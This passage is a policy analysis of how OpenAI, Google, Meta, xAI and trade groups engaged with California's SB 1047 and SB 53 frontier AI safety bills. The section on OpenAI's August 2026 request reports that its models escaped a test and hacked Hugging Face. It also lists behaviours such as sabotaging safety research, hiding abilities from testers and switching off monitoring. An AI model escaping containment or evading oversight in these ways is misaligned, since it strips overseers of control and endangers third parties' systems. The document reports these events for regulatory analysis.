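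This is a serious argument where weapons are concerned. An assessor can't judge whether a model brings an amateur closer to making a working pathogen without knowing which steps are hard, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. A state attorney general without access to it might sue over harmless failings and miss the dangerous ones. Kwon also pointed out that choices about open and closed models affect export controls and investment rules, which are federal responsibilities.

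But SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks on infrastructure and serious crimes by models acting largely on their own, and Kwon did not explain why a state should stay out of those. Under the bill, developers would have tested models for weapons knowledge, private auditors would have checked compliance, and courts would have settled disputes. State officials would not have had to run the tests themselves.

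Kwon also objected on economic grounds, warning that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. Neither estimated how many companies would do so. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument", since the bill would cover any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. His reply addresses the risk that companies would move but not the risk that they would withhold models, which would cut them off from one of the richest markets in the world.

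Kwon did leave states free to legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and to help build data centres and power plants, but he did not include the safety of frontier models in this list.

As evidence of federal progress, Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. By his description, one gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources, and one supported AI education. He did not describe any of them as requiring developers to test models or publish safety plans. OpenAI's 2023 commitments to the White House were voluntary. Kwon argued for federal regulation, but he did not identify any forthcoming binding federal rules in his letter.

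### Wiener's reply and the former employees' letter

Wiener answered the same day in a press release that Longterm Wiki preserves. He said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and that he was grateful OpenAI seemed to accept the bill's core, a safety evaluation for foreseeable risks. He said SB 1047 asked companies to formalise evaluations they had already publicly promised.

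The letter mostly supports him. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models. He objected to state bodies being in charge but did not criticize what the protocols had to contain. He did not discuss the compute threshold, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the shutdown capability, the fines or the standard of reasonable care.

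Wiener's line is still a little unfair, because an objection to which government will enforce a law is an objection to its enforcement provisions. The difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's is more important. Anthropic had sent fifteen requests that the Legislature could grant or refuse individually, but Wiener could have satisfied OpenAI only by dropping the bill.

Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, responded with a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill. They had already warned that OpenAI was in a reckless race for dominance. In the letter, they wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had repeatedly called for AI regulation but opposed it when there was an actual bill. They still hoped regulation might help OpenAI live up to its mission of building artificial general intelligence safely.

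In May 2023 Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. That would have been more intrusive than SB 1047, which did not require developers to have a licence. But Altman was asking Congress to act, so he did not flatly contradict himself by opposing a state bill. An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar defence, saying that the former employees had mischaracterised the company's position and pointing to the bills it had endorsed in Congress. The charge holds in a weaker form, because none of the bills on Kwon's list, as he described them, would have created the licensing agency that Altman had proposed.

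### The safe-harbour proposal

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote the company's next letter about frontier rules to Newsom on 11 August 2025, a month after Wiener had added the transparency rules to SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if the developer had either signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or ask Newsom to veto anything.

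OpenAI was close to qualifying on both counts. The week before, it had announced that it intended to sign the EU code. It had also committed to working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, on evaluations of its models' capabilities in areas relevant to national security. If California had adopted the proposal as Lehane worded it, OpenAI could have counted as compliant with SB 53 on the day it took effect, without having done anything the law required.

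The consequences for SB 53's duties would have been large:

- **Publishing a safety framework.** The EU code also requires a framework, but it does not oblige companies to publish it in full, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted. Californians could have lost the document on which most of the law depends.
- **Following the framework.** The Attorney General could not have fined a company for breaking its own framework if the company already counted as compliant. European regulators might have acted under European law, but California would have had no say in whether they did.
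- **Reporting to the state.** California would have had no right to incident reports or to risk assessments of models that companies use internally.
- **Independent audits.** The bill still required these from 2030 when Lehane wrote, and his proposal would have replaced them too.

His wording was broad enough to also cover the whistleblower rules, although a legislator drafting a law from one sentence of a letter could have left them out.

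The federal route required even less of a company than the European one. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI was voluntary, so the company could leave it. CAISI was not a regulator and could not penalise a developer that ignored its findings. The European route also had a gap, because Lehane's test was whether a company had signed the code, and a signatory could still break it.

OpenAI (2025) defended the proposal in a post the next day. It said about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures that year, and that a patchwork of them could slow innovation without improving safety. Lehane had argued in the letter that federal and European bodies could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that require sensitive information. OpenAI also wanted California to exempt small developers from rules that only large companies could afford to follow. It warned against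 a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which the company blamed for making housing much harder to build. It said Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to.

Much of this defence did not apply to SB 53. The bill did not require California to test models, and its main duties already fell on large developers, so they would have little effect on most of the startups OpenAI worried about. OpenAI's argument about duplication was stronger, because a company subject to both the EU code and SB 53 would have to produce similar documents for each. But the company could write and publish one framework for both.

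Critics also doubted OpenAI's motives. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called it "very disingenuous" for the company to plead for federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Transformer also quoted a private post by an OpenAI employee worried about the company's public messages. Brundage's complaint about missing principles applies less in 2026 than it did in 2025, because OpenAI has since published a blueprint for federal law with mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting.

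### What the final law allows

The Legislature put a much narrower provision into SB 53. It lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

| | OpenAI's proposal, August 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
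|---|---|---|
| What can replace state rules | The EU code or a similar framework, or an agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state designates |
| How strict it has to be | No test beyond "parallel" or "safety-oriented" | Substantially equivalent to state rules, or stricter |
| Which state duties it replaces | State requirements in general | Incident reporting |
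| What the company has to do | Sign | Notify the state and meet the federal standard |
| If the company falls short | Not addressed | A violation of SB 53 |

Neither arrangement OpenAI had relied on would qualify, because the EU code is not federal and a voluntary testing agreement is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

After Newsom signed SB 53, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed it as a path towards harmonizing state and federal rules. The company was praising the part of the law closest to what it had asked for. Lehane also continued to argue for nationwide rules in 2025, comparing AI with railways, aviation and the internet.

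Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, also describes opposition, but the article's text says only that OpenAI did not support the bill until after Newsom had signed it. Kwon said in October 2025 that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. The company never formally opposed the bill, but its comments requested an exemption under which the law would hardly have applied to OpenAI.

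### The subpoena to Encode

Kwon made that remark during a public argument with Encode, an advocacy group that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists as one of SB 53's three sponsors. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had explained SB 1047's amendments for one of that bill's sponsors the year before. In October 2025, Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August, while the Legislature was still considering SB 53, to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI.

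The subpoena arose from OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional business. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53. He believed the company was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind them all. He denied that Musk was behind Encode's work.

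Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk.

That explains the questions about Encode's money much better than it explains why OpenAI wanted documents about SB 53, a bill with no obvious bearing on the company's corporate structure. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the demand does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but a small organisation would feel the pressure either way. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great".

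### "Reverse federalism"

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was praising state laws on frontier AI. Lehane (2026) called the company's new approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would pass laws that mirror one another, the shared rules would become a national standard in practice, and Congress could then write that standard into federal law. Calvin questioned the name, writing "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me" in a post that The Next Web quoted.

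Lehane argued that every such law should require a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. SB 1047 contained versions of all of these when OpenAI opposed it, although it let companies redact what they published. In 2024 Kwon had argued that states should regulate only matters such as hiring bias, deepfakes and power plants. OpenAI had therefore changed its position on whether a state may regulate frontier safety at all.

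OpenAI's position on national security had not changed, and Lehane still wrote that states should not manage "significant national security risks" or carry out technical reviews that federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. He also warned against "policy creep", in which states add provisions beyond the core until the country has a patchwork of state rules again. On that view, a state should copy what other states have already done.

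In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but the company's support for SB 53 came after the bill was signed. Calvin, recalling the company's behavior at the time, found the claim "a little funny".

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version was pending when *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 had traded away provisions on safety and liability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban on release and brought the law much closer to SB 53. OpenAI backed the amended version, which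 was still stricter than California's law in places, including its deadline for incident reports.

The Illinois law, SB 315, is better evidence of a change. Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, a requirement Lehane singled out for praise in July. California's legislators had removed audits from SB 53 ten months earlier, so by supporting SB 315, OpenAI accepted a duty that California does not impose. OpenAI would still prefer Congress to set the rules for independent assessments.

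### The request of 21 August 2026

Five weeks after Lehane's warning about policy creep, OpenAI asked California to go beyond the other states. According to The Next Web, it was the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53. Its models had recently escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, and the law had not required OpenAI to tell the state. Mission Local wrote that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

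SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a model, and most of its incident categories apply only if someone has been hurt. In a LinkedIn post, OpenAI's global affairs team asked for two additions that would apply earlier. Developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that a model could not get around the company's internal controls. The cybersecurity rule would bring back something close to SB 1047's requirement that developers have security in place before training began.

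OpenAI defined a potential serious incident narrowly. In the words Chen quotes, it meant "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's "confidential information". The hack of Hugging Face fits this definition closely. But it leaves out many other worrying events, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety research, hiding its abilities from testers, or switching off its monitoring software, unless the model also threatens someone else's systems. The definition joins its two conditions with "and", so read literally, it also excludes an attack that shuts down another company's servers without exposing confidential information.

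Lehane reworded the request on 9 September, saying that OpenAI had advocated in California for a duty to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model in development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without authorisation. This version closes the gap for destructive attacks, because it covers models that alter or destroy systems or information as well as models that gain access to them. But it is narrower in another respect, because the duty begins only after a breach with material effects, whereas the August wording covered conduct that *could* cause a breach.

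Under Lehane's wording, OpenAI would have had to tell Hugging Face about the hack, but not California. Officials trying to learn how often models escape would still depend on companies to volunteer the information. Lehane supported reporting duties for other serious incidents, but at the federal level, and he said OpenAI was still working out which incidents those duties should cover.

The monitoring would be expensive. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who also quotes an executive as saying that such costs would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. By September OpenAI had expanded its monitoring during training and evaluation, so an amendment would have required other developers to do something OpenAI had begun to do voluntarily. Anthropic had similarly wanted SB 53 to require other developers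 to adopt its own safety practices.

Two of OpenAI's regular critics reacted differently. Calvin welcomed the substance, writing that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers and that it helps when OpenAI says so. Brundage complained in the Guardian that AI companies cannot deplore an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

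### What became of the request

OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day, but they do not appear to have amended SB 53. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), which summarizes the session's main results, discusses new laws on AI auditing and chatbots for minors, among others, but mentions no change to SB 53.

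On 9 September Lehane endorsed four other bills, all of which the Legislature had already passed:

- SB 813, which sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors;
- SB 1119, on companion chatbots for children and teenagers;
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes.

He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Newsom signed SB 1119 the next day, and SB 813 and AB 1405 also became law. These endorsements could encourage the governor to sign, but they came too late to affect the wording. The August request was riskier for OpenAI because legislators could have acted on it by writing stricter rules than the company wanted.

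They may still do so. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that at an Assembly hearing on SB 53 in late October, the committee chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the Legislature returned. Leathley also reported that Anthropic had written to Newsom that month that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. OpenAI's August request did not include this power.

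Incident reporting is still under discussion. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that California would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Companies' written notices to hacking victims would not achieve that on their own.

The state's latest plans go well beyond anything OpenAI requested. Recommendations Newsom published on 18 November would give California standby authority to cap automated AI research if it created a material risk of catastrophe, according to AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the state could also shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsom, who leaves office in January, has said he is ready to call a special session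 if legislative leaders agree. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) reported on 2 December that he also planned an order to let agencies put new AI rules into effect faster.

OpenAI also wants a way to pause AI development, but Lehane has called for national law to provide it. If the company holds to its July position that states should not manage major national security risks, it will probably resist giving California the power to shut a model down.

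## Google and Meta: opposition to SB 1047, and trade associations on SB 53

For most of the 2024 session, Google and Meta followed SB 1047 closely but left the public argument to trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Then in June, both companies wrote to legislators and to Governor Newsom's office, according to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024). Meta had never before spoken out on state AI regulation. By that month, the bill had passed the Senate almost unanimously and was moving through the Assembly with little resistance.

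### Meta's letter

In a five-page letter in late June, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote that Meta shared the aim of developing the most capable models safely, but that SB 1047 "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his two main complaints, which were that the bill would make companies meet "standards that don't exist" and that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

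SB 1047 required developers to test whether a model could cause or enable a catastrophe. Sherman's complaint about standards was that no benchmarks existed for this kind of testing. Companies and governments were still working out which ones to use, so a developer could not know in advance whether a court would consider its tests adequate.

In an August 2024 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren, whom OpenAI later quoted against SB 1047, called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy" and objected that the bill relied on guidance nobody had yet written. Anthropic had made a similar point in July, but it had also listed the changes that would win its support. Meta was less willing to negotiate. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was "a really hard bill to red line and fix", and Meta declined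 to discuss the amendments when they came in August.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June 2024 that SB 1047's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Meta and Google had both voluntarily committed to safety testing, as the Office of Senator Scott Wiener later pointed out. If a company can test its models well enough to keep that commitment, it can describe those tests in a safety protocol.

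Still, a voluntary promise carries little legal risk, whereas under SB 1047 the state could have sued a company over inadequate tests. The lack of benchmarks is a better argument against harsh penalties than against a duty to test. The August amendments eased the problem by letting courts compare a company's protocol with those of similar developers, which does not require an agreed benchmark, although a company would still have had to guess how the comparison would turn out.

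### The open-weight objection

Sherman also argued that the bill would hold developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. They would then stop publishing their models, and the market might narrow to a handful of models. This complaint mattered more to Meta than to its rivals. Its open-weight model, Llama, had been downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

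A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on servers it controls, so it can look for suspicious requests, block a customer, repair a faulty safeguard or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to other people's copies. Anyone can run a copy offline and train it further, and a little training may stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The company probably won't find out about the change and couldn't undo it.

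Two of SB 1047's duties are hard for a publisher of open weights to meet, because it cannot shut down copies on other people's computers or rely on monitoring to catch misuse.

#### Shutdown

The Legislature seems to have fully answered the objection about shutdown before Sherman wrote. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. It wanted users who intended harm to be liable instead. For its hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that limited "full shutdown" to training and to copies under the developer's control. A developer could put the off switch in the hardware that ran the model instead of in the model itself. Staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models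 would contain no "immutable kill switch".

#### Modified models

Responsibility for modified models was a harder problem. The original developer remained responsible for other people's changes if they used less than 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. That threshold was nearly a third of the computing used to train the smallest regulated model.

Committee staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over so wide a range. They compared two figures:

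- GPT-4's initial training used about 13 trillion tokens, the short fragments of text that a language model processes. This came from a leak that staff thought roughly right but not entirely reliable.
- OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens.

The second figure is about one 65-millionth of the first, which shows how far below the legal threshold a modification could fall and still change the model's behaviour. That change may be as harmless as a different tone, so the comparison does not show that 100 examples can turn a safe model into a weapon. The committee's remedy was to let a state regulator adjust the thresholds from 2027.

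Later amendments added the second condition, a cost of more than $10 million. This protected startups that built on Llama, very few of which would spend that much. It did not help Meta, because the original developer remained responsible for every modified version that fell short of either condition.

The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" helped Meta more. A company that published its model could then have defended itself by showing that it had tested how easily the safeguards could be removed and what the model could do without them. It would not have had to foresee every method an outsider might devise.

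#### What the amendments left

The final bill still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule would have affected open and closed models differently, because a company with a closed model could count its monitoring and refusals as safeguards, while a publisher of open weights would have to assume that somebody would remove them. It might therefore have been lawful to release a closed model but not an open one that was equally capable of explaining how to make a pathogen.

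Wiener told Meta that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", and for most models that was true. But for a model with dangerous enough capabilities, reasonable care could have meant keeping the weights private. Supporters can reasonably say that this was the bill's purpose, because a publisher loses control of a model when it releases the weights and so has to take precautions before then. The open-source objection is strongest against rules that treat a publisher as if it still had control after release, and the amendments had removed the clearest example.

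Open release also has benefits that a ban would remove. Independent experts can examine an open model's inner workings, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis of SB 53, and startups can build on it cheaply. Others shared Meta's worry. A week before the August amendments, Hugging Face, the Firefox developer Mozilla, and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, wrote to Wiener that they supported SB 1047's goals but wanted the bill improved so that it did not harm the open-source community (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 2024).

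Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The veto made this impossible to test. But Chinese developers already had three of the six best open models when he spoke, and DeepSeek became a leading example of Chinese progress in 2025 even though SB 1047 was not in effect. Chinese success would therefore have been weak evidence against the bill even if it had become law.

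### Google's letter

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration in June 2024. She argued that SB 1047 would inadvertently undercut innovation while doing little about known risks and harms. Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup.

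The open-weight objection applied less to Google than to Meta. Google has a long record of publishing AI software, including the language model BERT in 2018, but it kept its main Gemini models on its own servers, where it could monitor them and shut them down. For those models, its case against the bill depends on cost and legal risk.

Google's warning about California is hard to assess. Wiener compared such warnings with those made before California passed its privacy law in 2018, when people in the technology industry told legislators that "everyone was going to leave", which did not happen. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the privacy law governed how companies handled personal data, while SB 1047 could have stopped them from releasing a product.

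The two companies' formal positions did not match the tone of their letters. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis listed Google as "oppose unless amended" and Meta as having "concerns". Meta therefore had the milder label, even though it had said the bill misunderstood AI. Having "concerns" does not commit a company to opposing the bill, or to dropping its opposition if legislators change it.

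The Markup noted that the lengthy letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft contained little about SB 1047's protections for employees who report dangers. Google declined to comment on those provisions, and Meta declined to make McKinley available. A year later, trade associations attacked SB 53's whistleblower rules at length.

### The campaign for a veto

The August amendments did not soften the trade associations' opposition to SB 1047. A business coalition told the Assembly in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. Google took a weaker position on record, implying that the right amendments would end its opposition. When the Assembly passed the bill, Chamber of Progress' *CA Legislature Passes AI Bill* (2024) dismissed it as a law based on "science fiction fantasies". The AI Alliance, a group launched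 by IBM and Meta, told Newsom that a veto would allow a more balanced approach.

In its request for a veto, published by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), the coalition reminded Newsom that many of its members had backed his executive order on AI and the White House's voluntary commitments. It said it would "even support doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the next year, perhaps building on new standards from the US AI Safety Institute.

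SB 53 was close to such a bill, since it built on the voluntary commitments and set no technical standards. The associations still did not support it. The coalition had not promised to accept fines or reports to the state, which SB 53 added to the voluntary commitments, but its members could no longer object that California was dictating tests.

### Positions on SB 53

Google and Meta registered no position on SB 53 with the Assembly privacy committee in July or September 2025. Meta may still have been active, since a news report on the signing, *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, named it among the companies in a lobbying battle over the bill. The trade associations' letters list requests that can be compared with the final text, whereas private lobbying leaves no such record.

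In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed two associations as opposed outright, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. By September the Business Software Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Los Angeles County Business Federation had joined them. The list of outright opponents grew while Wiener was narrowing the bill, though some groups may not have updated their positions after the last amendments.

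The Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and covered hypothetical dangers, such as a model evading human control. It feared that companies would be investigated for what a model might do rather than what it had done. It also criticised a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, although according to the committee's summary, the July text based its threshold on the number of computing operations, not their cost.

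The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet took the more flexible position of "oppose unless amended". They wrote jointly in July and again in September, after the main amendments. They thanked Wiener for his improvements and said what they still wanted, a change in tone from 2024.

#### Model risk or company size

Both letters asked that SB 53 regulate models by their risk instead of their developers' size. The associations fairly quoted Newsom's veto message and the Working Group's report, including its example of DeepSeek. SB 53 does exempt a startup with a dangerous model from its heavier duties while imposing them on a rich company whose model may be harmless.

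Their alternative is difficult to apply because it requires knowing which models are dangerous. Before training begins, a company knows how much computing it plans to use and how much revenue it had last year, but it can learn what the model can do only by testing it. The purpose of the bill was to make companies describe and report on those tests. A rule limited to dangerous models would still need an easy way to decide which companies have to test for danger. The Working Group suggested that training compute might serve as this first filter, and the July letter quoted the passage.

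The associations also suggested that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks for measuring what models can do. That would be a good solution once such benchmarks exist, but Sherman's main complaint a year earlier had been that there were none.

#### Secrets

In July the associations compared the bill's requirement that companies describe their cybersecurity practices in detail to a bank posting online where its cameras are and how often it empties the vault. The comparison omits the bill's redaction rule, which let companies remove anything that endangered their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

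They also asked to redact other "confidential or proprietary information". That would have badly weakened the law, since a company can treat almost any unpublished safety assessment as confidential. In September they raised a more practical worry, that summaries of internal risk assessments held by the Office of Emergency Services would attract hackers and foreign governments. The bill already required the office to restrict access to those summaries, but a state agency can still fail to protect them.

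#### Whistleblowers

In their September letter, the associations objected to a whistleblower law for one industry. They wrote that existing laws already protect employees who report illegal conduct or unsafe working conditions. They wanted a clear line because researchers working on new technology often disagree about what counts as a risk.

The associations said their requests would align SB 53 with the Working Group, but on this point they asked for the opposite of its recommendation to protect whistleblowers who report more than illegal conduct. An employee who reported managers for skipping a promised test might have had no protection under the rules the associations preferred.

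#### Time to correct mistakes

The associations wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct any violation before the state could impose a fine. They also wanted fines limited to material failures, and called a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error excessive. A correction period makes sense when a company publishes a report late or leaves out a required section, but less sense when it releases a model without the safeguards it promised in its framework, because fixing the fault two months later does not undo the exposure to risk in the meantime.

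### What changed between July and September 2025

The table compares the 5 September text with the bill the committee approved in July, including the amendments Wiener accepted there. Both versions and the joint letters come from the committee's analyses.

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 | What the joint letters asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | No request; the July letter addressed a text without audits |
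| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | Regulate by model risk, not company size |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models, unless it justifies leaving some out | Only models above 10^26 operations | Do not cover every large foundation model |
| Changes to the bill's scope | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology advises, Legislature decides | Deny the Attorney General unchecked power |
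| Catastrophic risk | Relies on a separate list of "dangerous capabilities" | One definition, with exemptions for public information and lawful federal activity | Merge overlapping terms; add these exemptions and others |
| Safety framework | Describes practices "in specific detail" | Describes the company's approach | Allow more general descriptions |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state | Protect sensitive information |
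| Transparency report | Results and reasoning | Summaries, which a model card can contain | Rely on model cards and high-level summaries |
| False statements | Banned if material | Exempt if reasonable and in good faith | Punish only intentional or reckless statements |
| Reportable incidents | Some without any harm | Mostly those causing actual harm | Remove vague triggers |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Fine only material failures |
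| Time to correct a violation | 30 days for the least serious | None | At least 60 days |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected as employees | Not protected | Protect them, but do not call them employees |
| Models modified by others | No general exemption for the original developer | No general exemption | Exempt the original developer |

Much of the table fits the staff's account that Wiener narrowed the bill for its opponents. The changes to the definitions, the level of detail and the Attorney General's powers follow the July letter closely.

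Other changes weren't what the associations had asked for in their letters. Wiener raised the revenue threshold, which made company size more important, although the associations wanted it to matter less. The higher threshold relieved developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million but made no difference to Google or Meta, which are far above both figures. They gained more from the removal of audits and the lower maximum fine.

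Legislators gave the industry more on contractors than the July letter had requested. The associations had objected to defining contractors as "employees" because they feared confusion about employment status, and they suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The Legislature instead removed contractors from the protections. Staff noted that outside auditors and the specialists who test models for weaknesses would lose the protections too.

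The July version of SB 53 gave companies 30 days to correct unknowing violations that endangered nobody. Legislators removed this grace period when they replaced three tiers of penalties with a single maximum. The lower fine was probably worth more to most companies than the grace period, but the associations objected to both the fine and the loss of the grace period in their September letter.

### How far an association speaks for its members

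In the summer of 2024 Transformer found that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and other large technology companies were all either lobbying against SB 1047 or paying members of associations that were. Those associations included TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, though Transformer noted that members do not necessarily share all of a group's positions. Anthropic, for example, sent Newsom its favourable assessment in the same week that the business coalition called the bill beyond repair.

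The associations acknowledged such disagreements in their July 2025 letter on SB 53. In a section on "areas of competing viewpoints in industry", they warned legislators against giving some companies an advantage over others. The section covers several issues, including incident deadlines, transparency reports and responsibility for modified models. The letter therefore doesn't show that Google and Meta agreed on those points with each other or with every other member of the three associations.

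The trade associations' request about responsibility for modified models is the one that can be tied most closely to a single company, Meta. In July 2025 the associations asked that companies not be liable for changes made by later developers, and in September they asked again that a developer's duties not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". Companies with closed models could also benefit, since they sell fine-tuning services to customers. But Meta had made this argument in 2024, when Sherman objected to making developers answer for uses they could not prevent, so it is reasonable to read the request as Meta's position even though Meta did not sign it. The Legislature did not grant the request. SB 53 excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm.

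## xAI and Elon Musk: the owner's endorsement and the company's own record

xAI has left a thinner public record on the two bills than any of the other four companies. Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, endorsed SB 1047 in a two-sentence post. For that bill, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists nothing else from xAI, although the institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also looks for consultation submissions, testimony and lobbying through trade associations. xAI may have written to legislators without the institute knowing. But nobody can hold a company to a position it hasn't stated in public, so the evidence on xAI comes mostly from what it did once SB 53 was law.

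### Musk's post of 26 August 2024

Musk endorsed SB 1047 on X five days after OpenAI came out against it and two days before the Assembly voted. He called the decision "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but thought that "all things considered" California "should probably pass" the bill, according to Fortune. He explained that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, "just as we regulate any product/technology" that might endanger the public.

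Musk's post gave a reason to regulate AI in general and didn't mention audits, shutdown, injunctions or any other provision of the bill. It gave supporters a famous name from the industry, but no new or specific argument for opponents to answer. The post had no obvious effect on the outcome. The Senate had already passed an earlier version almost unanimously, and Newsom vetoed the final one a month after the post.

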